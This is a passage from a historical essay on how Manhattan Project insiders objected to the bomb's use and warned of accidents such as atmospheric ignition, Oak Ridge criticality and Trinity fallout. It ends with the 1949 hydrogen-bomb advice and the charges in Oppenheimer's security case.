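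According to the Department of Energy, neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the memorandum to Roosevelt, so it never reached the person it was meant to persuade. Groves had nothing to do with this. Its authors were near the top of the project and had the Secretary of War on their side, but the memorandum went no higher than the petition would the following summer.

On 24 October Bush tried another approach, writing to Conant about the long-term control of biological weapons. Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein's site, explains that the two men meant to use germ warfare, which they could discuss openly, to learn what kind of regulation might work for a bomb they could not mention.

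Within a year, their proposal for the bomb itself reached a president again. Stimson had wavered in the meantime, doubting at Potsdam that any system of control could work with a police state. But on 11 September 1945 he urged Truman to approach Russia, after talks with Britain, about an agreement to limit the bomb as a weapon. When Truman asked for views after a cabinet meeting on 21 September, Patterson fully backed Stimson in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. That autumn, Byrnes consulted Bush and Groves on a plan for the United Nations to handle control, and asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. According to the Department of Energy, they replied the next day that production should continue until talks had progressed enough for the president to announce a halt, and that the bomb material could then be stored in bars for later use in power plants.

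So the idea finally got a proper discussion, although the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a system of control. Bush and Conant's forecast was fairly accurate. The first Soviet test came a little under five years after their memorandum, whereas Groves had been telling people to expect it to take twenty.

### Szilard calls on Byrnes

Szilard had first tried to see Roosevelt. Einstein wrote to the president asking him to meet Szilard, but the letter was still unopened on Roosevelt's desk when the president died. Szilard then tried to reach Truman through an acquaintance with connections in Kansas City, Truman's part of the country, and the White House referred him to James Byrnes. On 28 May 1945 Szilard went to Byrnes's home in South Carolina with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, a senior scientist at the Met Lab. He brought the memorandum he had written for Roosevelt.

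Szilard reached Byrnes, perhaps the most influential adviser, in the last week when doing so might have affected the decision. Byrnes sat on the Interim Committee as Truman's personal representative, and the committee was to discuss the bomb three days after the two men met. Historians believe that Byrnes and Truman settled the matter on 1 June.

Szilard's meeting with Byrnes went badly. Szilard later recalled that Byrnes was worried about the Soviet hold on Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Byrnes had also heard from Groves that Russia had no uranium. Szilard came away thinking that the world would have been better off if Byrnes had been the Hungarian physicist and he the American Secretary of State. In his 1958 memoirs, Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in policymaking had made a bad impression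 on him.

Both accounts date from years after the meeting, and each man had a reputation to protect, but the substance of their accounts fits what Byrnes did the week they met. The Interim Committee followed his general lead and tentatively decided that the United States should keep its nuclear superiority while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union. Szilard got a hearing but failed because Byrnes, who understood that the bomb would alarm the Russians, considered this an advantage.

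The visit also gave Groves another item for his file on Szilard.

### Brewster's letter and Bard's memorandum

Oswald C. Brewster, who had no famous friends, was an engineer at the Kellex Corporation, a contractor that worked on separating uranium isotopes. He had supported the race against Germany. On 24 May 1945 he sent a letter of some 3,000 words through Army channels to Truman, Stimson and Byrnes. Mitchell (2023), in *The Amazing Saga of Manhattan Project Engineer*, calls him the project's one true internal whistleblower, though he did not leak anything.

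Brewster expected the bomb to destroy cities, spread radiation and drive even America's friends to want bombs of their own, because they could not be sure of American friendship in twenty years. He would accept a demonstration on a target in Japan, but preferred that the United States not use the bomb at all. He also argued that the president should get "disinterested counsel" from people outside the project, because everyone advising Truman had worked on it and had a personal stake in its success. The Franck committee had not pressed this point. It is a shrewd objection to the Interim Committee, and it holds even if Brewster was wrong about the bomb.

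Stimson read Brewster's letter within about a week. He passed it to General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, as a "remarkable document" from an honest man, and wanted Marshall to feel the force of its logic. The petition later took thirteen days on the same Army route, though the letter suggests that the route could be quick. Brewster wrote alone, before the government had decided, and he had no history of quarrels with Groves.

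The praise had no practical effect. The minutes of the Interim Committee meeting on 31 May show no sign that Stimson or Marshall mentioned the letter. Both men had misgivings of their own. Marshall had warned on 29 May of the "opprobrium" that a badly considered use of the bomb could bring, and Stimson told Truman on 6 June that he was uneasy about bombing whole cities. Neither man turned these doubts into a different plan.

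Mitchell writes that Stimson also took the letter to Truman, though nothing indicates that the president read it. Mitchell adds that by then the decision was more or less made and Truman was on his way to Potsdam, but that is a poor explanation, since the letter was written in May and Truman did not leave until July. Brewster's family has no record of a reply. Nobody arrested Brewster, but he later claimed that agents had followed him and tapped his phone. Only Brewster makes this claim, although Groves's treatment of Szilard makes it easy to believe.

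Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, had much more standing. He was a member of the Interim Committee when it recommended an attack without warning, but on 27 June he wrote a memorandum disagreeing, which George Harrison sent to Stimson the next day. Bard's request was narrower than that of the scientists who wanted to avoid military use, though Burr groups him with them. He wanted Japan to have some "preliminary warning", two or three days ahead, so that the United States could keep its reputation as a great humanitarian nation. He also suspected that Japan was looking for a way to surrender.

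Historians disagree about whether Bard took this to Truman. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, and that Truman replied that he had already considered the question of a warning thoroughly. Barton Bernstein counters that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. Bernstein's case is stronger, because people seldom deny having advised a president, especially when the advice later looks good.

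The evidence about John McCloy, an Assistant Secretary of War who attended a White House meeting on the invasion of Japan on 18 June, has the same problem. After the war, he recalled suggesting that the United States let Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, tell Japan about the bomb. He said Truman was interested but Byrnes blocked the idea. But according to another historian, Forrest Pogue, McCloy raised the subject by asking why the United States did not use the bomb. The surviving minutes refer only to "certain other matters".

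### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, is usually named as the only scientist to quit the project for reasons of conscience. Makhijani, an engineer who writes on nuclear policy, points out that the émigré scientists had joined because of Germany, and that by late 1944 it was entirely clear that Germany was no atomic threat. Rotblat concluded that he no longer had a reason to be there.

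The account of Joseph Rotblat's departure comes mainly from an essay he published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1985. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a thick file that made him out to be a Soviet spy, and he showed that much of it was invented. They let him go on condition that he not tell his colleagues why. He was to say instead that he was worried about his wife, which was also true, as he had been unable to get her out of Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

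Rotblat wrote this forty years later, when he was best known for leaving, so the details about the file call for some caution, though there is no doubt that he left.

His exit freed him from taking part, as he wanted, but it achieved nothing as a protest at the time because nobody could tell that it was one. His reason for leaving applied equally to dozens of his colleagues. If he had been free to explain it, some of them might at least have reconsidered whether to stay, which Feynman later said he forgot to do. The security officers evidently saw this too, since they needed a cover story. Rotblat's concern barely passed the first of the five steps.

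It's hard to blame him for accepting the condition. He was a foreigner suspected of spying in wartime, and he might not have been allowed to leave unless he agreed to keep quiet. After Hiroshima he could speak, and he spent the next half century campaigning against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Rabinowitch later said he had seriously considered going to the public before Hiroshima. According to Mitchell, he felt Americans had a right to know what their leaders were about to do in their name. He kept quiet. The penalties for a leak were severe, and there is no record of anyone else in the project coming close to going public.

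After 6 August the bomb's existence was no longer secret, and the same people could talk to reporters, legislators and each other. Scientists at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations that autumn and soon joined them into a national federation. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* describes Szilard, Franck, Rabinowitch, John Simpson and scores of colleagues giving lectures, writing opinion pieces and explaining the bomb to politicians.

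In early October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill on atomic energy that War Department lawyers had drafted for the Interim Committee. It would have set up a part-time commission, let serving military officers hold the top posts, and imposed long prison terms on scientists who breached security. May's committee held one day of hearings on it. The scientists protested so strongly that he had to hold a second day, at which Szilard testified.

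Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had sent a telegram in support of the bill. The Chicago scientists had been unable to answer the Scientific Panel in June, but in October they publicly contradicted its members. Truman's support for the bill faded. Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill that put civilians in charge, and in August 1946 Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act, which created the AEC.

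The scientists did not win this alone. Some of Truman's own staff disliked the May-Johnson bill, and senators had their own reasons for wanting the subject out of the military committees. The scientists also didn't get everything they wanted. The new act kept strict controls on information, with penalties up to death for giving away secrets with intent to injure the country. It also cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, which Roosevelt had promised at Hyde Park in a paper Congress had never seen.

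John Mark Hansen, the political scientist who wrote the *Atlantic* article, goes further and credits the scientists with helping to prevent any later use of the bomb in war. This claim is much harder to show. The United States went on to build hundreds of bombs, then thousands, under the civilian agency the scientists had fought for.

### Rank, access, timing or the request itself

| Route | Who read or heard the objection | Answer | Cost to the objector |
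|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's talks, 1944 | Churchill and Roosevelt | Refused, with no reasons given in the Hyde Park paper | An order for enquiries into him |
| Bush and Conant's memorandum, September 1944 | Stimson | Broad sympathy, but nobody sent it to Roosevelt | None known |
| Rotblat's resignation, late 1944 | His superiors and security officers | Permission to go if he hid his reason | His post, and suspicion of spying |
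| Brewster's letter, May 1945 | Stimson, who passed it to Marshall. Truman possibly received it | Praise from Stimson, no known reply | Surveillance, by his own account |
| Szilard's visit, May 1945 | Byrnes | Rejected in person | More material for Groves's file on him |
| Bard's memorandum, June 1945 | Harrison, probably Stimson | None on record | None known |
| Public campaign, 1945 to 1946 | Congress, the press, Truman's staff | Long debate | Little at first, although the AEC later turned on Oppenheimer, its own adviser |

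None of the six wartime attempts changed the plans for the bomb, so they can show how far each kind of advantage got someone, but not what it would have taken to succeed.

High rank did less to get objections heard than one would expect. An unknown engineer's letter was read and admired by the Secretary of War, while Bush and Conant could not get a paper passed from the Secretary to the president. Rank did help protect objectors. Bush and Bard suffered no consequences, while Bohr, Szilard and Rotblat all came under suspicion. But those three were also foreign-born, and their fears for the future all involved the Soviet Union in some way, which by itself would have worried a security officer in 1944.

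Access let scientists deliver a concern, but it did not secure agreement. Bohr and Szilard reached the right people, who heard them out and said no. A text that reached the president also did not necessarily reach his advisers. Roosevelt received Bohr's memorandum, but Bush's notes contain only a garbled version of the proposal. Stimson, by contrast, handed Brewster's own words to Marshall.

Objecting before the decision made very little difference. Bohr raised his concerns more than a year before it, and Szilard reached Byrnes in the last days before it, but neither got any further than Bard, who wrote almost four weeks after it.

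The content of the requests explains more. Bohr, Bush and Szilard wanted the president to give up a monopoly that he or his closest adviser hoped to use. Brewster wanted him to give up the weapon itself, and Bard wanted him to give up surprise. The campaigners of 1945 asked Congress to put civilians instead of officers in charge of the same bombs, which required Truman to give up almost nothing. One wartime proposal that was accepted also required little of him. It asked him to tell Stalin about the new weapon, and he gave up even less by saying as little as possible.

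The risk of granting a request can change over time, however. On 13 June 1945 Joseph Grew, the Acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, wrote to Truman that the United States should promise to preserve the institution of the emperor. Grew had rank, access and more knowledge of Japan than anyone around the president. A draft of the Potsdam terms included such a promise, but Byrnes was inclined to reject it, and the published version left it out. In August, after two cities had been destroyed and Japan had offered to surrender if the emperor could stay, Truman let him stay. Grew's advice had not changed since June, but it no longer looked like a concession that might prolong the fighting. The historian Herbert Bix thinks that an earlier promise would probably not have ended the war.

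## Warnings about accidents, and why some were acted on

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a few fellow theorists in Berkeley, California, whether an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. By one account, a colleague told him within an hour that it could not. Nobody who objected to bombing Japan ever got such a quick, direct answer. Teller's question was different because it was about an accident, which the project's leaders had as much reason to fear as he did.

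### Teller's question

The group was discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. Teller wondered whether, if that heat could ignite heavy hydrogen, it could also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. Hans Bethe, who had worked out how the sun burns and later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, described the scene in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, then his superior, who was on vacation at a lake in Michigan.

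Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* and Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* both date this visit to July 1943. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, which fits much better because by July 1943 Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos under Groves, and Bethe had answered the question long before.

Compton wrote in his 1956 memoirs, *Atomic Quest*, that the two men agreed that unless the theorists reached a firm conclusion that the bomb could not explode the air or the sea, "these bombs must never be made". The concern had therefore reached a senior official within days, and he took it seriously.

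Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He thought Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Serber (1992), in *The Los Alamos Primer*, remembered the question lasting only a few hours. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's version, Bethe returned after an hour and said "rubbish". These stories all date from decades later, when everyone knew the answer. Bethe was more careful soon after the war, when Time reported that he told a Senate committee only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely".

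The project studied the problem further rather than rely on Bethe's first estimate. At Los Alamos, Teller gave it to Emil Konopinski. Time's *The Work of Many Men* credits Konopinski with proving that a fusion reaction could not spread even if one started.

### Energy gained and energy lost

The best-known version of the calculation is a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They finished it in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, so it does not show exactly what anyone knew beforehand. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, and its reasoning was probably similar.

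The three men compared two rates:

1. **Energy gained.** When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electron volts (MeV), mostly as the motion of the fragments. These fragments hit other nuclei and heat them.
2. **Energy lost.** The hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons. The electrons give it off as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei, and because air is transparent to those X-rays, the energy escapes.

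A fire can spread only if each new region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The authors called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the danger. It assumed that any two nuclei that collided with enough energy would fuse, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, energy losses exceeded gains thousands of times over at the lower temperatures it considered. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

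A margin of 1.6 for the survival of life on Earth is less alarming than it sounds, because it applies to a temperature that no bomb could produce in the open air. Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb heats the surrounding air to only about a million degrees. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, roughly the temperature at the center of a star, radiation losses would exceed the energy from the likeliest reactions by a factor of at least 10²⁶.

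A spreading fire would also need a large volume of hot air to start it. The fastest fragments travel about 57 meters before they stop, so they would escape from a ball of hot air with a smaller radius. About one kilogram of material fissioned in the Trinity bomb, but heating a ball of that radius to 10 MeV would require more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium to fission completely, even if all the energy went into the air.

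"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" leaves open a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way than the one it analyzes. It calls for more work because its argument is complex and lacks a good experimental basis. In October 1945 Teller had told Fermi that the risk was greater at the first test, in July, than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the July test meant extrapolating further from known facts. Teller was trying to make the hydrogen bomb sound safe, so he may have overstated the earlier doubt.

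According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements came only in the early 1950s, from an accelerator built for the purpose at Oak Ridge. They showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young physicists at the accelerator what the measurements were for. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller calculation, which ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

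### Where "three in a million" came from

In many retellings, the scientists put the chance of destroying the world at just under three in a million and went ahead. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, in which Compton tells Buck that he would have stopped if the odds were more than "approximately three in one million" and that the calculation came out slightly lower.

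The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the number in the *Bulletin* in 1975. Bethe replied that nobody had ever found such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had died in 1962 and so could not settle the matter. Horgan's retelling changes the number to one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

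Bethe was almost certainly right that nobody calculated these odds. The theorists were comparing two rates of energy flow, which gives a ratio, not a probability. Nautilus points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's memoirs nearly word for word, so it is hard to tell how much Compton told her. In the memoirs, he demanded a firm conclusion rather than a low enough probability.

Ignition was physically impossible, but Bethe's reply does not fully settle the question, because the people relying on the calculation in 1945 also had to consider whether it contained a mistake. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 million tons of TNT. It yielded 15 million, because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The case against ignition had a far larger margin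 for error, since several independent arguments supported it. Still, an honest estimate in July 1945 would have included a small chance of an oversight, which nobody could have calculated from the physics of nitrogen.

The organization did worse at passing the answer back. Bethe said that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, so the idea that the air might catch fire went on "spooking in his mind". Serber adds that the question appeared in a document sent to Washington, where officials kept rediscovering it and sending it back. On the morning of the test, Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether it would happen. James Conant, who was watching, was so startled by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

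### The first reactor

Compton took a bigger practical risk in November 1942. Fermi's pile was supposed to be built in the Argonne Forest outside Chicago, but a labor dispute delayed construction there. Fermi suggested building it under the stands of the university's football stadium instead, and Compton agreed.

Fermi had a good technical case that the pile could be controlled. Most neutrons in a chain reaction appear at once, but a little under 1 percent emerge seconds later. As long as the pile needs those late neutrons to keep going, its power rises slowly enough for a person to control it with rods of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. His team also hung a weighted emergency rod from a rope, which a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and three others waited on top of the pile with buckets of cadmium solution. On 2 December Fermi ran the pile at about half a watt.

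Compton did not tell Groves beforehand, and he never asked permission from Robert Hutchins, the university's president. He wrote in his memoirs that Hutchins could not judge the physics and would have had to say no to protect the university, and that this answer would have been wrong.

This account is candid, but its reasoning would justify keeping almost anyone from objecting. Compton assumed that only people who could follow the calculation should have a say, even though the university and the surrounding neighborhoods would have suffered if Fermi had made a mistake. Fermi was right, and in early 1943 his team took the pile apart and rebuilt it in the forest.

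### Uranium in water at Oak Ridge

The warning at Oak Ridge was about a danger that compartmentalization had helped create. The workers did not know what they were handling. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, and they thought the plants were safe as long as that much was never in one place.

Late in the war, Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist from Los Alamos, saw workers moving large containers of uranium solution and realized that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A bare sphere of highly enriched uranium metal must weigh about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but in water less than one kilogram can be enough. Such a reaction could release a burst of radiation that would kill anyone nearby, though it would not explode like a bomb.

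Richard Feynman told the rest of the story in a 1975 lecture. Oppenheimer had Segrè inspect the whole plant while theorists at Los Alamos worked out how much uranium could safely collect in one place. Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge, where he wanted to explain the physics to the engineers. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army refused, that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for about five minutes and agreed. The engineers then changed the design.

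Feynman was a practiced storyteller, and thirty years of retelling may have shaped the five minutes and the exact wording. But the danger was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at one of the Oak Ridge plants and started a chain reaction, exposing eight workers to radiation, all of whom survived.

Oppenheimer's sentence was clever because it made the officer responsible for the consequences of keeping the secret. If he refused to share it and people died, everyone would know the decision had been his. The Chicago scientists had no comparable leverage over Groves, because nobody needed them to certify the bombing of a city.

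### Fallout from the Trinity test

On 16 June 1945, a month before the test, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee warned the test director, Kenneth Bainbridge, that radioactive material could fall from the bomb's cloud onto populated areas. They suggested binding the soil near the tower with concrete and oil so the explosion would lift less of it. Hirschfelder later recalled that few people believed them, but nobody dared ignore the possibility.

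James Nolan, an Army doctor at Los Alamos, took a safety plan to Groves at Oak Ridge. By Nolan's account, Groves asked him whether he was "some kind of Hearst propagandist", a reference to the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst. Groves feared that preparations for an evacuation would attract attention, but he accepted that the Army needed a plan. The Army stationed roughly 150 men near the test site with vehicles to move people out. Monitors were to follow the cloud, and Groves told the governor of New Mexico that martial law might be necessary.

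The Army did not warn the residents. It had a cover story ready about an exploding ammunition dump, and in the version it released, it said that gas shells might require evacuating a few civilians. The timing was also a compromise. Truman was at Potsdam and wanted a result, so the test went ahead in a week of thunderstorms, although rain delayed it from 4:00 to 5:30 a.m.

The cloud drifted northeast and dropped fallout on ranches. Monitors found the highest readings in a canyon about 20 miles away, and only later learned that a family lived nearby. The Army evacuated no one. On 21 July Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band nearly 90 miles long. He recommended that no one live within 150 miles of any future test site. But in 1951 the government began testing in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

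National Cancer Institute researchers estimated in 2020 that fallout from the Trinity test may have caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, though the figure is very uncertain. Congress first made people downwind of the test eligible for federal compensation in July 2025.

### Why the project listened

A physicist could turn most of these fears into numbers, such as the rate at which hot air loses energy, the kilograms of uranium in a tank, or the seconds before the delayed neutrons appear. Anyone with the training could check the numbers, and whoever was wrong could admit it without conceding an argument about values. The petitioners against bombing Japan could not offer Truman this kind of evidence, because no one could calculate how much a surprise attack would damage postwar trust.

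It also mattered who gave the warning. Teller was a member of the group he warned, and Oppenheimer personally took the question to Compton. At Oak Ridge, Feynman was 26 or 27 and had little authority, but he was speaking for Los Alamos. Nolan, a captain, got his plan accepted but was insulted in the process.

The remedies were also cheap. The Oak Ridge engineers could rearrange tanks and keep producing uranium, and Fermi could add control rods and buckets of cadmium solution. Groves sometimes accepted a much more expensive precaution, but one that still let the project continue. For example, he moved the large plutonium reactors from Tennessee to Washington State, partly because an accident would have threatened Knoxville.

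I think the fallout warning shows most clearly how much it mattered whether a remedy would disrupt the Army's plans. The Army adopted the parts of the safety plan that fit with secrecy and the date of the test, such as monitors and waiting trucks. It did not tell families what might be coming or wait for a long spell of good weather. It also mattered who would be hurt. The Army would have lost its plant and its uranium in an accident at Oak Ridge, while fallout landed on ranchers who had nothing to do with the project.

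These features did not guarantee success. Fermi reportedly warned Louis Slotin, who was bringing bomb cores close to a chain reaction by hand at Los Alamos, that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing it that way. Slotin had good reason to trust Fermi, and a safer method would not have delayed the program for long. In May 1946 the screwdriver he was using slipped, and he died nine days later. A similar accident had killed his colleague Harry Daghlian the previous September, but the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand only after Slotin's accident.

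The ignition case is also weaker evidence of caution than it looks. Compton said he would have stopped the bomb, but he never had to, because the calculations were reassuring. Nobody knows what he and Groves would have done if the calculations had left real doubt, when they believed they were in a race with Germany.

### Who decided how much risk was acceptable

Someone in Washington had heard about the ignition question, and Conant evidently knew of it. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he had found no evidence that the scientists raised it with civilian leaders. In Germany, Hitler did hear about it. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and Heisenberg gave no definite answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted", although *Nautilus*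 notes that this was not why the German project faded.

The American scientists reached the right answer without consulting a president. A president could not have checked Bethe's work himself, but he could have asked someone outside the project to check it, or decided how certain he wanted to be. The people who judged the danger had all joined an effort to build the bomb. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who specialized in high pressures, raised this problem with Bethe before the underwater bomb test of 1946. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He was especially worried that the public would turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. His message reached Groves, with no clear effect.

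In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Johnson (2016) finds much the same arrangement in later American law. Federal agencies largely decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough, and outsiders have little chance of challenging them in court. His opening line, that the Manhattan Project scientists "wagered" on the atmosphere, is unfair to people who spent years on the calculation, but his comparison of safety standards is striking. Regulators often act when a private company's product has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. In 2000 a government laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than one in 10,000. The report the laboratory had commissioned called this a comfortable margin.

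Johnson multiplies such odds by the number of people at risk, so a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone counts as more than 700,000 deaths. By the same arithmetic, using the world's population in 1945, the threshold Buck attributed to Compton would have meant accepting the equivalent of about 7,000 deaths.

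## The Oppenheimer security hearing

The scientists in Chicago had given most of their advice about the bomb without being asked. In October 1949 the AEC, the project's civilian successor, asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb two months earlier. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, which recommended against the effort. Four years later the government listed his opposition among its charges when it suspended his security clearance, the official permission to see classified information.

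### The advice of October 1949

Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, who had served on the Franck committee, was in Sweden.

The eight supported work on atomic weapons. In the opening part of its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) asked the AEC to study building more plants for bomb material and to work harder on battlefield atomic weapons. It also backed boosters, which would use a little fusion fuel to make an ordinary atomic bomb more powerful.

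The committee then explained that the Super would need an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a heavier and much scarcer form. Only a test explosion could show whether a design worked. Even so, the committee gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once the ignition worked, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding deuterium, which was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might devastate hundreds of square miles, and a bomb carried by ship would have no technical limit on its explosive power.

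For this reason the committee thought that nobody could use the Super on military targets alone, and that its use would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. That wording implies that the atomic bomb had already advanced the policy. Three of the men who agreed to it had helped to recommend the bomb's use in 1945: Oppenheimer and Fermi on the Scientific Panel, and James Conant on the Interim Committee.

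All eight opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex saying that "a super bomb should never be produced." They feared it might become a weapon of genocide. They did not think American work on it would deter the Russians from building one, and they argued that if the Russians used theirs, the United States could retaliate about as well with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also argued that by holding back, the United States could set an example and place some limit on how total a war could be.

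Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a minority annex that condemned the Super more harshly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but asked for a looser commitment. They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and according to the committee's report, they would make American restraint depend on the Soviet reply. They thought instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

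The minority's proposal was more practical, because the majority would have given up the weapon without asking for anything in return. Both groups relied on atomic bombs to deter a Soviet Super, which was reasonable in 1949. The committee's forecast was good for the United States, which exploded a hydrogen device in 1952, but too hopeful about the Soviet Union. The majority thought it far from certain that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, but the Soviets had it in six years.

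This advice got further than anything from Chicago had. The AEC appended it to the report that put the question to Truman, which is reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The committee met again in December, and no member wanted to change his view. Meanwhile, AEC commissioner Lewis Strauss, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied hard for the Super. On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on "all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. His short statement did not discuss the committee's arguments.

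Oppenheimer offered to give up the chairmanship a few months later because he had opposed the program his committee would now advise on. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay in *Partisan Review* by the critic Diana Trilling, the offer was not accepted. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, and Oppenheimer then favored building the weapon.

### Strauss, Borden and a new rule

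Oppenheimer annoyed powerful people on subjects besides the hydrogen bomb. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case, describes several. At a congressional hearing in 1949, he ridiculed Strauss's fears about exporting radioactive isotopes while Strauss was in the room. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes Joseph Volpe, then the AEC's general counsel, as saying that Oppenheimer had learned somewhere "to go for the jugular". He angered the Air Force, which wanted large bombs and the planes to carry them, by recommending small battlefield weapons and better air defenses. In July 1953 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* for telling the public roughly how many bombs the country had and what they could do.

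These people could use his past against him. Between about 1938 and 1942 he had given money to the Communist Party and associated with its members, who at various times included his wife, his brother and several of his students. The FBI had kept a file on him since March 1941. The Army knew about all this when he ran Los Alamos, and the AEC knew when it cleared him in 1947.

Under Executive Order 10450, which President Eisenhower issued on 27 April 1953, loyalty was no longer enough to keep a federal job. A person's employment also had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so the government could remove someone whom nobody suspected of treason. That summer Strauss became chairman of the AEC, after telling Eisenhower that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the program.

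In November William Borden, a former staff director of Congress's atomic energy committee, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had earlier commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb program that blamed Oppenheimer for much of its delay. An AEC security official called Borden's letter "a rehash of old stuff". The FBI thought Borden had distorted many of his facts but still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat.

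Eisenhower could not easily ignore the letter, because Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was accusing one official after another of Communism, had already looked into Oppenheimer and might hear of the letter. On 3 December the president ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Oppenheimer was in Europe and did not learn of this until 21 December, when Strauss showed him a list of charges and raised the possibility of his resigning. He had less than a day to decide. He consulted lawyers in Volpe's office, which the FBI had bugged at Strauss's request, and then refused to resign, because doing so would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve the government.

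### The letter of charges

The AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent the formal letter two days later. In 1945, as an Army colonel, he had passed Szilard's petition on to Groves.

Most of the charges in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953) concern Oppenheimer's ties to Communist friends, relatives and organizations before 1943. The most serious is about Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French and a close friend. In the winter of 1942 to 1943, Chevalier told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance could pass technical information to Soviet scientists. By Oppenheimer's account, printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the two men talked briefly in his pantry and agreed that doing this would be terrible. But Oppenheimer waited about eight months to tell security officers, then gave them a false and more elaborate story, and refused for months to name Chevalier.

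The last charge was about the hydrogen bomb. Nichols made several accusations in it:

- Oppenheimer strongly opposed the bomb from the autumn of 1949 on moral and political grounds, and by claiming that it was not feasible and that the country lacked the people and facilities.
- He went on opposing it after Truman's decision and did not cooperate fully.
- He had the committee's reports distributed to senior people at Los Alamos to turn them against the project.
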